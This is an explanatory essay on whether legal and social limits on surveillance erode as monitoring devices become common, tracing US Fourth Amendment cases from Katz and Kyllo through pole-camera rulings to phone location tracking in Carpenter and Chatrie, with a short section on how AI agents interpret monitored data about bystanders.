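# Do limits on AI monitoring erode as the technology becomes routine?

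## Monitoring norms and what it means for one to erode

A monitoring norm is a shared rule about who may observe whom, by what means and for what purpose. Some monitoring norms are laws, such as the rule that police need a judge's permission to tap a telephone. Others are closer to manners, such as the expectation that a neighbor may notice who comes to the door but should not keep a log of it. These norms can weaken as monitoring tools become ordinary, either because people stop noticing the tools or because the rule itself refers to what people have come to expect. A monitoring norm erodes when it loosens through exposure or entrenchment rather than for reasons that the people observed would accept on reflection.

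The thermal camera shows why erosion is harder to establish than it sounds. In 1991 William Elliott, an agent of the US Department of the Interior, began to suspect that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana under lamps at home in Florence, Oregon. In January 1992, Elliott and Dan Haas scanned the building from a car with an Agema Thermovision 210, which turns infrared radiation into a grayscale picture. The garage roof and one side wall appeared hotter than the rest. The camera was uncommon but available to the public. According to the opinions in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the maker had produced close to a thousand units of that model, and anyone could rent one by calling a toll-free number. A few months before the ruling, the prosecutor Barton Aronson wrote in *New Technologies and the Fourth Amendment* (2001) that most people probably had never heard of thermal imaging and had no real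 opinion about it.

Today a small thermal camera plugs into a phone, costs a few hundred dollars and helps homeowners find drafts. There are more of these cameras now, but that does not mean that people expect a stranger to scan their walls, that they would mind it less, or that the police may do it more freely.

### Four things that move separately

A kind of monitoring raises four separate questions: how often it happens, whether people predict that it will happen to them (a descriptive expectation), whether they think it ought to happen (a normative expectation), and what the rules allow. Much confusion about privacy comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to all.

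People may not expect monitoring that does happen. In the Kyllo case, police scanned houses whose occupants had probably never heard of the device. People can also expect monitoring that doesn't happen. In a footnote to the Supreme Court's *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a case about telephone records, Justice Harry Blackmun imagined a refugee from a totalitarian country who wrongly assumes that American police are listening to every call. He used another example in the same footnote to show that people can expect an intrusion without approving of it. If the government announced on national television that officers would from now on enter any home without a warrant, viewers would soon stop expecting privacy at home, but nobody would conclude that they had lost their claim to it.

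Legal rules do not necessarily follow public opinion or the spread of a technology. Telescopes have been on sale for centuries, yet, as Aronson pointed out, police still may not use a very powerful one to look through house windows without a warrant. The rule on thermal imaging became stricter. Before *Kyllo*, by the dissenting justices' count, all the federal appeals courts that had settled the matter allowed police to scan a home without a warrant. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in that case, by five votes to four, that the scan was a search, at least while such devices are not in "general public use". Public opinion can have had little to do with either the earlier rule or the stricter one, since on Aronson's account there was hardly any.

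### What counts as a search

The main test for police surveillance in American constitutional law mixes several of these questions together. It is based on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Officers generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and the Supreme Court restated the requirements for one in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A neutral magistrate must find probable cause, meaning solid factual grounds for believing that the search will turn up evidence. The warrant must also set out the scope of the search with particularity, so that officers cannot treat permission to look for one thing as permission to look through everything.

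None of this applies unless the officers conducted a "search." An officer who walks past a marijuana plant on a front lawn, for example, needs no permission to look at it. For much of the twentieth century, judges decided whether something was a search by asking whether officers had physically intruded on someone's property.

That changed with *Katz v. United States* (1967), excerpted by the National Constitution Center. Federal agents who suspected Charles Katz of passing gambling information by telephone had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded his end of the conversation. The government stressed that the booth was partly glass, so anyone could see the caller. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the majority that Katz had wanted to keep out "the uninvited ear", not the eye, and that a person who shuts the door and pays the toll may assume that the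 call is private. He added that it made no difference that the device had not pierced the wall.

Later courts adopted the "reasonable expectation of privacy" test from Justice John Harlan's separate opinion in the same case. Police action counts as a search when a person has shown an actual expectation of privacy and that expectation is one "that society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable.'" The first condition concerns the person's state of mind. The second is ambiguous because "reasonable" can describe a sound prediction, as when it is reasonable to expect rain, or a fair demand, as when it is reasonable to expect an apology. Stewart's phrase for the caller, "entitled to assume" privacy, suggests a fair demand. But Harlan added that people talking in the open could not reasonably expect privacy, and that judgment seems to rest largely on how likely someone is to overhear them.

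If judges rely on what people predict, they face a problem of circularity. Surveillance changes what people predict, so a practice can alter the standard by which a court will judge it. Blackmun's television example was an attempt to deal with this. He wrote that where influences "alien" to Fourth Amendment freedoms have conditioned people's expectations, a court should ask a normative question instead. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, complained that the majority never explained when such cases arise or why the one before it did not qualify. He thought judges should always ask which risks people ought to have to bear in a free society. That seems the better reading of the footnote's logic. An announcement on television and a slow accumulation of equipment can leave people with the same low expectations, and it is hard to see why a judge should set those expectations aside only when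 an announcement caused them.

### The third-party doctrine

*Smith* shows what happens when an argument does rest on prediction. Patricia McDonough, a Baltimore woman, had been getting threatening calls from a man who said he had robbed her. Police suspected Michael Lee Smith and, without a warrant, asked the telephone company to install a pen register on his line to record the numbers he dialed. It recorded a call to McDonough, which police used to get a warrant to search Smith's home.

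The majority held that the pen register was not a search. Blackmun reasoned that telephone users know they are giving the numbers they dial to the company, and know it can record them because their bills list long-distance calls. He also relied on a broader rule from *United States v. Miller* (1976), which held that a bank customer has no constitutional claim to privacy in the bank's records of his finances. The customer "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another," that the other will hand the information to the government. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, information that a person voluntarily gives to a company loses its constitutional protection against the government, even if the person gave it for one limited purpose and trusted the company to keep it private.

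Marshall disputed both steps. He argued that people who know a telephone company tracks calls for billing do not therefore expect the police to get the list, and that people do not really act voluntarily when they use something they cannot do without. The doctrine survives, but in *Chatrie* a majority of the Supreme Court refused to apply it to the location history that Google had gathered from users' phones, reasoning in part that living with a phone is not a choice to share one's movements in any ordinary sense.

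### Contextual integrity

Marshall's first objection was that a fact can be appropriate to share with one recipient but not another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a general theory of privacy on much the same idea. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that gathering and sharing information must suit the setting it comes from and follow that setting's norms. On this view, privacy does not require secrecy, so patients can tell doctors a great deal and tenants can show landlords their finances without losing privacy, because those flows are appropriate.

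One has to describe an information flow fully to judge whether it is appropriate. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five things to specify: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the condition on which it travels. This condition, which Nissenbaum calls a transmission principle, might be consent, confidentiality, or a warrant. In *Smith*, the numbers stayed the same, but the recipient changed from a telephone company to the police, and the condition changed from running a telephone service to investigating a crime. The method also distinguishes a street camera from a passerby, whom the people being watched can see in return. This answers the common defense of street cameras that people in public are visible to any passerby anyway.

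Under the theory, a flow that breaks an established norm is suspect but not automatically wrong. Nissenbaum gives established norms the benefit of the doubt because she sees them as settled compromises between many interests. A challenger can make a case against them, but it has to address the interests of those affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. In medicine, for example, confidentiality serves health because patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away. But when a disease is contagious, giving some information to public health officials may serve health better, even against a patient's wishes.

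Giving current norms the benefit of the doubt makes slow change hard to detect. Mihailis Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, objects that a company can move from an accepted practice to an unacceptable one in steps too small to notice, because each step is judged against a norm that has already shifted. Diamantis also foresees a ratchet, in which monitoring increases easily but is hard to reduce. A company that loses in court can adjust its product and try again, while an individual who loses has no such second chance, and the practice becomes established. Diamantis is predicting how judges would behave if they adopted the theory as law, not reporting cases. Still, the point about benchmarks is sound, and Nissenbaum had conceded in an earlier book, which Diamantis quotes, that the framework seems to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice". Detecting erosion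 therefore requires a comparison with the norms at some fixed date before the device spread.

### Telling erosion from a change of mind

Norms about monitoring often change for good reasons, so a useful definition of erosion can't include every loosening. At airports, strangers X-ray travelers' bags and pat them down, which would be outrageous at a bus stop. Many travelers can say why they accept this: a weapon on an aircraft can kill everyone aboard, the search is brief, and everyone in the queue goes through it. To the extent that open debate about these reasons explains why people accept the searches, the norm was loosened by persuasion rather than eroded.

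Suppose the airport keeps the scans and later lets the police run them against a list of people with unpaid fines. Nobody argues for this in public. Travelers go along because they are used to the machines (exposure), and the airport carries on because it has already paid for the system and trained its staff to use it (entrenchment). That would be erosion, even if the original search at the same checkpoint remained justified.

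The definition concerns how a norm loosened. It leaves open whether the new arrangement is bad, since people can drift into a practice that good reasons happen to support. Whether familiarity can itself justify a practice is a separate question. The definition also depends on what people would accept on reflection, which no one can observe directly, so researchers have to infer it from indirect evidence.

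If a monitoring device spreads first, and people then become more accepting of monitoring or the law loosens without any new argument, exposure is a plausible cause. This sequence does not prove it, because the people who mind monitoring least may be the first to buy the device. Following the same people over time, or comparing similar places where only one installed the system, gives better evidence. So does telling people what a system records and who receives it. If approval drops sharply once they know, it was probably not based on reasons. The evidence can be more direct for rules, because judges and officials often write down why they relaxed one, and sometimes the stated reason is that the practice has become routine.

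A rise in the number of people who expect to be monitored does little by itself to show that a norm has eroded. Someone who comes to expect shops to film their customers, but still resents it, has changed a descriptive expectation and kept the normative one. If surveys generally found that pattern, it would count against the idea that attitudes erode, although the law might still loosen if judges mistook resignation for consent. Rules that tighten as a technology spreads also count against erosion. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court cited surveys in which the share of Americans with a smartphone rose from 56% in 2013 to 91% in 2025, and the majority treated people's dependence on phones as a reason to protect the data. Loosening is also poor evidence of erosion when it follows an open argument, comes with limits and stops when the argument fails.

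### What AI agents add

The older devices recorded little information, and a person had to interpret it. A pen register could not show whether anyone had picked up the phone. Elliott's camera showed pale patches on a wall, and Elliott concluded that there were lamps behind them. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user, often by reading the user's screen, files, messages or surroundings. It can do the interpreting itself. For example, it can work out who has fallen out with whom from a month of messages. If it has a memory, it can bring that up long afterwards in another task, and it can act on it, for instance by leaving someone off an invitation.

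Norms designed for raw data are harder to apply once the data is interpreted. Nissenbaum describes a "data food chain" in which analysts derive richer information from poorer, and asks whether the norms that govern the poorer kind are enough for the richer. The chain starts with mouse clicks, motion-sensor readings and bare coordinates, which mean so little on their own that privacy norms hardly cover them. Interpretation also makes it hard to count how often monitoring happens. When an agent reads an entire inbox to find one invoice, it is unclear whether it has monitored everyone who wrote to the user or nobody.

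Unlike the user, the people who wrote the emails and the guest who walks past the user's camera did not choose the agent. They are bystanders, people observed by a device or agent that someone else chose to use, and they may not know there is anything to object to.

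## How the thermal imaging rule ties privacy to the spread of devices

Danny Kyllo could not object to the thermal camera because he did not know it was there. The scan took place at 3:20 a.m. and lasted a few minutes. Elliott added the result to informants' tips and utility bills, and a magistrate judge issued a warrant based on all three. Agents then found more than 100 marijuana plants in Kyllo's home. Kyllo argued that the scan was itself a search and so required a warrant.

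A federal appeals panel first ruled for Kyllo, then withdrew its opinion and, after a change in its membership, ruled for the government. In its second opinion, the panel reasoned that Kyllo had not tried to stop the heat from escaping and that the camera had shown nothing intimate about his life.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the five-justice majority that police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn anything about the inside of a home that they could not otherwise have learned without physically entering it, at least when the technology is "not in general public use."

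Scalia rejected both of the government's main arguments. The government said that the camera picked up only heat leaving the outside of the house. Scalia answered that the listening device in *Katz* had picked up only sound waves that reached the outside of the phone booth, and the Court had still called that a search. The government also said that the scan revealed nothing intimate. Scalia replied that in the home "all details are intimate details," and suggested that even this crude camera might show when "the lady of the house" takes her nightly sauna. He added that officers could not apply a rule that protected only intimate details, since they cannot know in advance what a device will show them.

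The rule was meant to preserve the degree of privacy against government that existed when the Fourth Amendment was adopted in 1791. Nobody in the street then could measure the warmth of a stranger's rooms. If that is the baseline, the number of thermal cameras sold since should make no difference. Scalia warned against letting "police technology" erode the privacy of the home, but his words "general public use" seemed to allow that erosion once consumers commonly used the same technology.

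Justice John Paul Stevens recognized this problem in his dissent, although he wanted less protection for Kyllo than the majority gave. The four dissenters argued that heat that has left a house is exposed to the public, since anyone can notice that snow melts faster on one part of a roof than on another. Stevens also objected that the majority's general-use clause did not specify how much use counts as general. The record showed 4,000 to 5,000 units of an earlier model and 5,000 to 6,000 of a competing product, and Stevens doubted that the majority could simply assume these numbers were too low. He also called the criterion "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. Stevens closed the dissent, which FindLaw reproduces in full, by urging the Court to leave emerging technologies to legislators.

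Scalia offered little defense of the clause. He wrote in a footnote that the dissent's quarrel was with the Court's own precedent. Thermal imaging was plainly not "routine," he added, using a word from a case about an airplane, so there was no need to reexamine the point in this case.

### The view from the air

In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police flew over a backyard at 1,000 feet and photographed marijuana plants behind a ten-foot fence. The yard was part of the curtilage, the ground immediately around a home, which normally shares much of the home's protection. The Supreme Court still held that this was not a search. The majority reasoned that flying was routine and that anyone who glanced down from that height could have seen the plants, so the resident could not reasonably expect privacy from the same view.

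On the same day, the Court decided *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States*, in which the Environmental Protection Agency had photographed a 2,000-acre industrial plant from the air. The justices conceded that using "highly sophisticated surveillance equipment not generally available to the public," such as a satellite, might require a warrant. They did not think the agency's camera was that kind of equipment. Although it had cost more than $22,000, they described it as a conventional commercial camera commonly used in mapmaking.

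In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), police looked into a partly open greenhouse from a helicopter hovering 400 feet above it. The police won again, but the justices could not agree on what would have made the view private. *Peeping Techno-Toms and the Fourth Amendment* (Slobogin, 2002) distinguishes their answers. Four justices, Scalia among them, thought it enough that a private helicopter could legally have flown there. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor asked whether people actually fly at that height with any regularity, and voted for the police because Riley had offered no evidence that they don't. The four dissenters asked more narrowly whether members of the public commonly look into backyards from 400 feet. They were confident that this almost never happens, though one of them would have let the prosecution try to prove otherwise.

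Only the dissenters' version reflects what a homeowner might be relying on. People who live under a flight path know that planes pass overhead, but they also know that the passengers are asleep, reading, or too high up to care about anyone's yard. The majority in *Ciraolo* reasoned that because flying is common, people must put up with being inspected from the air, but it offered no evidence about how many passengers inspect anything.

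### How sales can change the law

Together, these cases suggest a loop, which the thermal camera illustrates. Manufacturers make the cameras affordable, and homeowners buy them to find drafts and plumbers to find leaks. A judge then has to decide whether thermal cameras are in general public use, finds that they are, and concludes that residents can no longer reasonably expect privacy from them. From then on, a police scan is not a search, so the Fourth Amendment does not require officers to have a warrant, probable cause, or even any suspicion before they scan a street.

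No one in this sequence has argued that police should be free to scan houses, or asked the residents. The judge infers from sales of thermal cameras that residents expect less privacy. That inference is doubtful, because a family that uses a thermal camera on its own attic knows such cameras exist but hasn't agreed that strangers may point one at the bedroom. Later sections examine whether surveys find a drop in expectations, but the legal loop does not depend on one, because a court can declare that expectations have changed.

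The clause has some merit. Orin Kerr points out in *Can the Police Now Use Thermal Imaging Devices Without a Warrant?* (2010) that courts have let police use flashlights since the 1920s, and a flashlight can also show an officer things that were once impossible to learn without going inside. A rule against all sense-enhancing technology would cover flashlights, and perhaps eyeglasses. The clause may have been meant to let police keep using such tools. If so, it is clumsy, because it distinguishes flashlights from thermal cameras by how common they are rather than by what they reveal.

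Much also depends on what "general public use" means, and Slobogin shows that it could mean at least three things. The first is that much of the public can easily buy the device, which Slobogin calls the "Wal-Mart test." In 2002, Wal-Mart sold a telescope with a magnification of 578 for $59.87 and an infrared night-vision scope for $129.87, while even a cheap thermal imager cost over $12,000. The second is that people often use the device, as they do flashlights and, to a lesser extent, telescopes. The third is that people often use the device for the purpose the police have in mind. Hardly any surveillance tool would pass this third test when police use it on homes, since people mostly use telescopes to look at the stars and thermal cameras to check their own walls. The third meaning would break the loop almost completely, and it is close to what the dissenters wanted in *Riley*. But *Ciraolo*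 and *Dow Chemical* point toward the looser meanings.

Lower courts reasoned this way about simpler tools well before *Kyllo*. In 1988 a South Dakota court allowed police to photograph the inside of a home through a zoom lens, partly because nobody had shown that the equipment was unusual. In 1996 a Washington court let an officer shine a flashlight into a mobile home, noting that a flashlight is "an exceedingly common device." But in 1980 a federal appeals court treated looking into a home with binoculars as a search, even though binoculars were common.

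Slobogin suggested that Congress could make it a crime for private citizens to spy into homes with visual surveillance devices. The "general public use" clause could then remain without weakening privacy, because lawful use of the devices to spy into homes could never become general, however many were sold.

### Three cameras outside Travis Tuggle's house

The loop is clearest in a case involving ordinary video cameras. Between 2013 and 2016, police investigated a methamphetamine ring in central Illinois and suspected Travis Tuggle of involvement. Without a warrant, they put a camera on a utility pole by the alley next to his house in August 2014 and added two more in late 2015, one of them a block away. The cameras recorded around the clock until March 2016. Officers could zoom, pan and tilt them remotely, watch live during business hours, and review the stored footage later. They counted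 more than 100 visits that looked like drug deliveries. Tuggle received a 30-year sentence.

In *United States v. Tuggle* (2021), a three-judge panel of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that none of this was a search. Judge Joel Flaum, writing for the panel, first considered the use of the cameras apart from how long they had run, and called this part "a straightforward application of *Kyllo*." He wrote that cameras are now in general public use, found in nearly everyone's pocket, on doorbells and on the walls of businesses. He reasoned that the police had used a common technology, from a place where they were entitled to be, to record what any passerby could see.

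Tuggle's better argument was that police with 18 months of footage can learn things a passerby who sees one visitor can't, such as who comes every Friday and who stopped coming after an argument. Under what lawyers call the mosaic theory, a series of observations can amount to a search, even if no single observation does, because together they reveal a pattern. The panel answered that the Supreme Court had never required lower courts to use the theory, and that it would not have helped Tuggle anyway, because the cameras showed one place rather than his movements around town and recorded only from the day police installed them. The panel also relied on the Supreme Court's 2018 decision on phone location records, in which the majority said it was not questioning "conventional surveillance techniques and tools, such as security cameras." That standard also changes with the market, since techniques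 become conventional mainly by spreading.

Flaum spent an unusual amount of the opinion attacking the reasoning he was applying. He wrote that the *Katz* test had opened the way to "a perilous circularity," in which people's expectations of privacy fall as they take up a new technology, and the government may then use the same technology on them. He warned that "once a technology is widespread, the Constitution may no longer serve as a backstop." He called cameras a perfect example and predicted that the same would happen with drones, facial recognition and smart devices. He found the 18 months "concerning, even if permissible," but did not think that an appeals court could draw a line at fewer days without guidance from the Supreme Court or Congress.

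Flaum also rejected a standard excuse for police technology, that officers could have done the same thing without it. No police force would keep agents on top of utility poles for 18 months, and he called it a fiction to pretend otherwise.

The popularity of cameras only partly explains the decision. *Kyllo* protects the inside of a home, and these cameras filmed a driveway and a front door. The panel could have reached the same result without mentioning doorbells, on the ground that Tuggle had left these areas in plain view. In 1987 another federal appeals court had found a search where police placed a camera to see over a ten-foot fence, and Flaum was careful to distinguish that case. But the plain-view argument is much weaker for 18 months of continuous recording, if one accepts that no human observer would ever have watched continuously for that long. Matthew Tokson objected in *Telephone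 Pole Cameras and Long-Term Government Surveillance* (2021) that people expect passersby to see them in their front yards now and then, but don't expect the government to film their homes and visitors without a break for more than a year. Tokson, whose work the panel had cited, also thought it odd to infer that a year and a half of filming is lawful because one second is.

*Tuggle* is therefore good evidence that widespread private use of a technology can count against a person in court, and weaker evidence that it changes the outcome. The case meets part of the definition of erosion. The judges gave as one reason for permitting the surveillance that the technology had become ordinary, and they said plainly that they were uneasy about it.

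### The rule settles in

Three years later, the Seventh Circuit faced the question again in *United States v. Charles House* (2024). Police had trained a pole camera on House's home in Anderson, Indiana, for 13 months, and House conceded that *Tuggle* was against him. A new panel reaffirmed *Tuggle* and repeated that a pole camera is a technology in general public use. By then the Fifth and Tenth Circuits had also upheld such surveillance, as the Sixth had before *Tuggle*. The First Circuit, sitting with all its active judges, had split evenly. State courts have been more divided. South Dakota's highest court held that two months of filming was a search, an appeals court in Colorado held the same for three months, and the highest court in Massachusetts reached a similar result under the state's constitution.

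Judge Ilana Rovner agreed that House should lose but wrote separately that the court should overrule *Tuggle*, partly because artificial intelligence is growing more powerful. Software can now identify faces in pole camera footage, read license plates and compare what people do across several surveillance systems. A pole camera may look much the same as it did in 2014, but police can learn far more from its footage. Courts would miss this change if they considered only whether the public commonly uses cameras.

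Rovner's concurrence also shows why a loosened rule is hard to tighten again. She noted that House would have gained nothing even if the court had overruled *Tuggle*, because American courts generally let prosecutors use evidence that police gathered in good-faith reliance on binding precedent. Defendants therefore have little reason to challenge the rule, since they can persuade the judges that it is wrong and still go to prison on the footage. Police who lose such a case have to change only their future practice. This is a modest version of the ratchet that Diamantis predicted for private companies.

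### Thermal cameras, a quarter century on

If the loop worked mechanically, the thermal camera should have been among the first devices to complete it. Kerr raised that possibility less than nine years after the ruling. By 2010, Amazon was selling a Black & Decker infrared thermometer for $50, and full thermal cameras started at about $2,000. Kerr roughly repeated the experiment in *Kyllo* with his own $120 thermometer from a hardware catalog. He scanned the outside walls of his house in winter with the furnace running and could locate the radiators, because the wall next to each one was 5 to 10 degrees warmer than the rest.

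Kerr concluded that there was a "plausible case" that police could now do the same without a warrant, at least with the simple thermometers. He was not sure, because no court had explained how widely a device must be used to count as in "general" use. It was also unclear whether a thermometer that reads one spot and a camera that produces a whole image count as the same device. If they do, the popularity of the thermometer could allow police to use the camera without a warrant. Otherwise, a court would have to count them separately.

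Thermal cameras have become cheaper still since then, but no court appears to have held in a reported case that police may scan a home without a warrant because thermal imagers are now common. In *House*, the Seventh Circuit still cited the thermal imager as the "prototypical example" of a technology that police may not use this way, without considering how many the public now owns. Only a few paragraphs later, it approved the pole camera because cameras are everywhere.

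This counts against the idea that protection falls automatically as sales rise, but how much depends on why the courts have been silent. Police know *Kyllo* as the case that requires a warrant for thermal imaging. If they get warrants or don't use the camera, no defendant has a warrantless scan to challenge, and no judge has to decide whether the device has become common. If that explains the silence, the ruling has held because it stopped the practice early, and nobody has yet tested whether it would survive a direct challenge. Judges might also refuse to drop the warrant requirement even once the devices are common. The words "at least" leave them free to keep protecting the home, and Scalia's founding-era baseline gives them a reason to. Unlike a pole camera, which films what the neighbors can see, a thermal camera reveals something about the inside of the house, where the justices have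 been least willing to weaken protection.

Courts can also avoid the problem by comparing what a device shows with what the naked eye could see, because that comparison gives the same result however common the device becomes. In 2025, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon police erred in use of aerial surveillance camera for marijuana bust*, the Oregon Court of Appeals rejected evidence that a state police sergeant had gathered by using a powerful camera to look into a woman's private structures from a plane at nearly 5,000 feet. The judges made this comparison and ruled that police need a warrant to use technology to see what was "otherwise indiscernible." The court called its decision narrow, and around the same time Oregon lawmakers approved $1.2 million for the police to buy another camera of the same model. Alaska's Supreme Court has likewise refused to make protection depend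 on whether equipment is commercially available.

### Waiting for norms to settle

American law already contains one possible safeguard against the loop. In the *Smith* footnote, Blackmun told judges to set aside expectations that "alien" influences have conditioned. This works well enough when a government lowers expectations by decree, but much less well when private purchases lower them. Almost all the cameras that Flaum listed to show how common the technology had become were private, and it would be strange to call a homeowner who buys a video doorbell to protect packages an influence alien to constitutional freedom. Scalia and Flaum both cited *Smith* for other points, but neither discussed the footnote. Courts could still use it in a limited way, by refusing to count cameras that police and cities have installed when they ask how common cameras are, so that the government could not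 lower the standard with its own purchases.

Some judges have responded to the uncertainty by waiting. In *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010), a case about text messages on a work pager, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether the Fourth Amendment protected the messages, warning that judges risk error if they rule on a technology "before its role in society has become clear." Kerr has defended this caution, arguing that rules made too early may fit a device that soon changes. His example is *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), in which the Court allowed wiretapping without a warrant and took almost 40 years to correct itself.

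Tokson and Waldman (2021), in *Social Norms in Fourth Amendment Law*, argue that waiting favors the police, who can use the technology freely while judges hold back. Norms may take decades to settle, if they settle at all. They also reject the lesson Kerr draws from *Olmstead*. By 1928 the telephone was 52 years old and police had been tapping lines for more than 30 years. In their view, the majority went wrong because it read the Fourth Amendment too literally, and waiting several more decades would only have prolonged unsupervised wiretapping.

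Their other objection is that companies that profit from data shape the norms in the meantime, by designing products that encourage people to share it. Facebook, for example, made its privacy settings difficult to find and use. Lower courts then held that whether the Fourth Amendment protects a user's posts depends partly on those settings, and required defendants to show that theirs had been strict enough. A judge who waits for a norm to emerge and then adopts it may give constitutional force to a company's design decisions.

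Tokson and Waldman count *Kyllo* as an example of this hesitation, because the clause allows the answer to change once people's habits do. That seems only half right. The clause postpones a question, but the ruling came early, when by most accounts the public had hardly heard of thermal imaging, and the protection it created has so far outlasted the conditions the clause attached to it. By contrast, when the Seventh Circuit first ruled on pole cameras in 2021, doorbell cameras were already in use across the country, and the judges treated that as a reason to allow pole cameras. The comparison supports the case for ruling early, although it covers only two technologies, which differ in what they reveal.

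Waiting does not always favor the police, either. In *Katz* the majority protected telephone calls partly because the public telephone had come to play a "vital role" in private communication. That argument would have been harder to make when few people had used one. Widespread use helped the caller there, as it later helped phone owners in *Chatrie*. In both cases the judges considered how much people had come to depend on the technology in their own lives, whereas the judges in *Tuggle* considered how often people point it at one another.

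## How courts tightened protection as location tracking spread

People bought cameras to film their surroundings, and judges have counted the spread of those cameras against the people they film. Location tracking spread differently, because people began to carry the trackers themselves. When the Supreme Court first ruled on electronic tracking, police had to hide a transmitter in something that a suspect would take along. By 2026 most suspects carried a phone that could record their movements, and the Court had become much stricter about when police could see the record.

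### A drum of chloroform

The 3M company told a Minnesota narcotics investigator that a former employee, Tristan Armstrong, had been stealing chemicals useful for making illegal drugs. Officers found that Armstrong was now buying similar chemicals from a Minneapolis supplier. With the supplier's consent, they put a beeper, a small radio transmitter, inside a five-gallon drum of chloroform that Armstrong then bought. They followed the drum by sight and by radio to the house of Darryl Petschen, who drove it on into Wisconsin. When Petschen began driving evasively, the officers gave up the chase, and at about the same time they lost the signal. About an hour later, with the help of a helicopter, they found it again at a secluded cabin occupied by a man named Knotts. They watched the cabin on and off for three days, got a warrant and found a drug laboratory.

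In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that tracking the drum was not a search. Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that anyone who drives on public roads reveals their route and destination to anyone who wants to look. He admitted that the officers could not have found the cabin by sight alone, but thought this did not matter because a police car could in principle have followed Petschen the whole way.

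Knotts warned that a ruling for the government would allow round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen without a judge's knowledge. Rehnquist answered that if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever appeared, there would be "time enough then" to decide whether different principles applied.

In *United States v. Karo* (1984), suspects took a tracking beeper into a house. The Court held that monitoring it there was a search, because the signal could show whether an object or a person was in the home at a particular time. The government had argued that no judge could issue a warrant for such tracking, since a warrant must name the place to be searched and officers were using the beeper to find that place. According to Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, the Court answered that a warrant could describe the object that would hold the beeper, the reasons for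 installing it and how long the tracking would last.

Together the two cases drew the line at the front door. It made no difference how many people owned beepers.

### The whole of a person's movements

*Knotts* remained the Court's latest ruling on tracking cars on public roads for 29 years, until *United States v. Jones* (2012), which concerned a GPS device that the government had attached to a suspect's car. A GPS device lets officers monitor a car from a distance, while a beeper helps officers who are already following someone.

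Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, held that the government had conducted a search by physically intruding on the car, and he did not consider what drivers expect. The majority found this holding consistent with *Knotts* and *Karo*, according to the official summary reproduced by Constitutional Law Reporter (2012). On its own, this reasoning would have given phone owners little protection, since police can get a phone's location without touching it.

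An overlapping group of five justices went further in two separate opinions. Justice Samuel Alito argued that police had rarely followed suspects for a long time because it was difficult and expensive. People therefore assumed that officers would not, and "simply could not," record every movement of a car. Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that even brief tracking can expose a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a defense lawyer.

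Taken literally, Alito's argument is open to the circularity problem, because cheap tracking would soon falsify the assumption it rests on. Later majorities avoided this by treating that assumption as fixed. In *Chatrie*, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Supreme Court that a new technology "should not transform" what people had reasonably thought they could keep from the government. Under this approach, the benchmark is what people expected before the technology arrived. The Seventh Circuit used no such benchmark when it approved pole cameras because cameras are now everywhere.

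The next case involved phone location records rather than a device that police had installed. A phone creates a cell-site record each time it connects to a nearby antenna, and wireless carriers keep these records for their own purposes, such as finding weak spots in the network. Officers investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores ordered carriers to hand over the records for Timothy Carpenter's phone. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held by five votes to four that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Takes Fourth Amendment Case about Cell Phone Location Data* (2018), noted that police would now need a warrant in most circumstances, instead of the court order they had previously used under a federal statute.

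Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that people leave their cars but take their phones into homes and doctors' offices. Cell-site records also cover the past movements of every phone user, so police need not decide in advance whom to follow. The government relied mainly on the third-party doctrine, arguing that Carpenter had given his location to the carriers. Roberts replied that cell-site records reveal far more than dialed numbers or bank slips, and that phone users do not really "share" them, because phones are "indispensable to participation in modern society."

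The Supreme Court noted in *Carpenter v. United States* that there were 396 million cell phone accounts in a country of 326 million people. Few technologies are more widely used. A judge who applied *Kyllo*'s "general public use" clause mechanically might have taken that as a reason to protect phone users less.

Roberts called the decision narrow. According to the UNC School of Government's *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), he left open whether police could get a "tower dump," a list of every device that connected to one antenna during a certain period. He also said the Court was not questioning older applications of the third-party doctrine or conventional tools such as security cameras.

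### Nineteen phones near a credit union

On May 20, 2019, a man handed a note demanding $100,000 to a teller at a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. When the teller said she could not get that much, he drew a gun and left on foot with $195,000. Witnesses and camera footage indicated that he had been talking on a cell phone as he approached, but police could not identify him. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about phones that were in a given area at a given time.

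The area was a circle with a radius of 150 meters that also included a church. Google held the data because hundreds of millions of people had turned on its Location History service. Google first gave police anonymous records for the 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. Police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of data on each, including movements outside the circle. Some of these records showed trips to homes, a school and a hospital. Police then chose three users, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area right after it.

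Geofence warrants had spread quickly. Google received its first one in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. No court had clearly required police to get a warrant for this location data. Lopez (2026), in *After Chatrie, the Real Fight Over Digital Privacy Is Just Beginning*, points out that police got warrants because Google insisted on them.

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that police conducted a search when they acquired Chatrie's location data. Kagan found Location History far more precise than the records in *Carpenter*. Those records placed Carpenter within a sector of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles, an average of 101 times a day. Location History could place a phone within about 20 meters, typically 720 times a day, and could estimate which floor of a building it was on.

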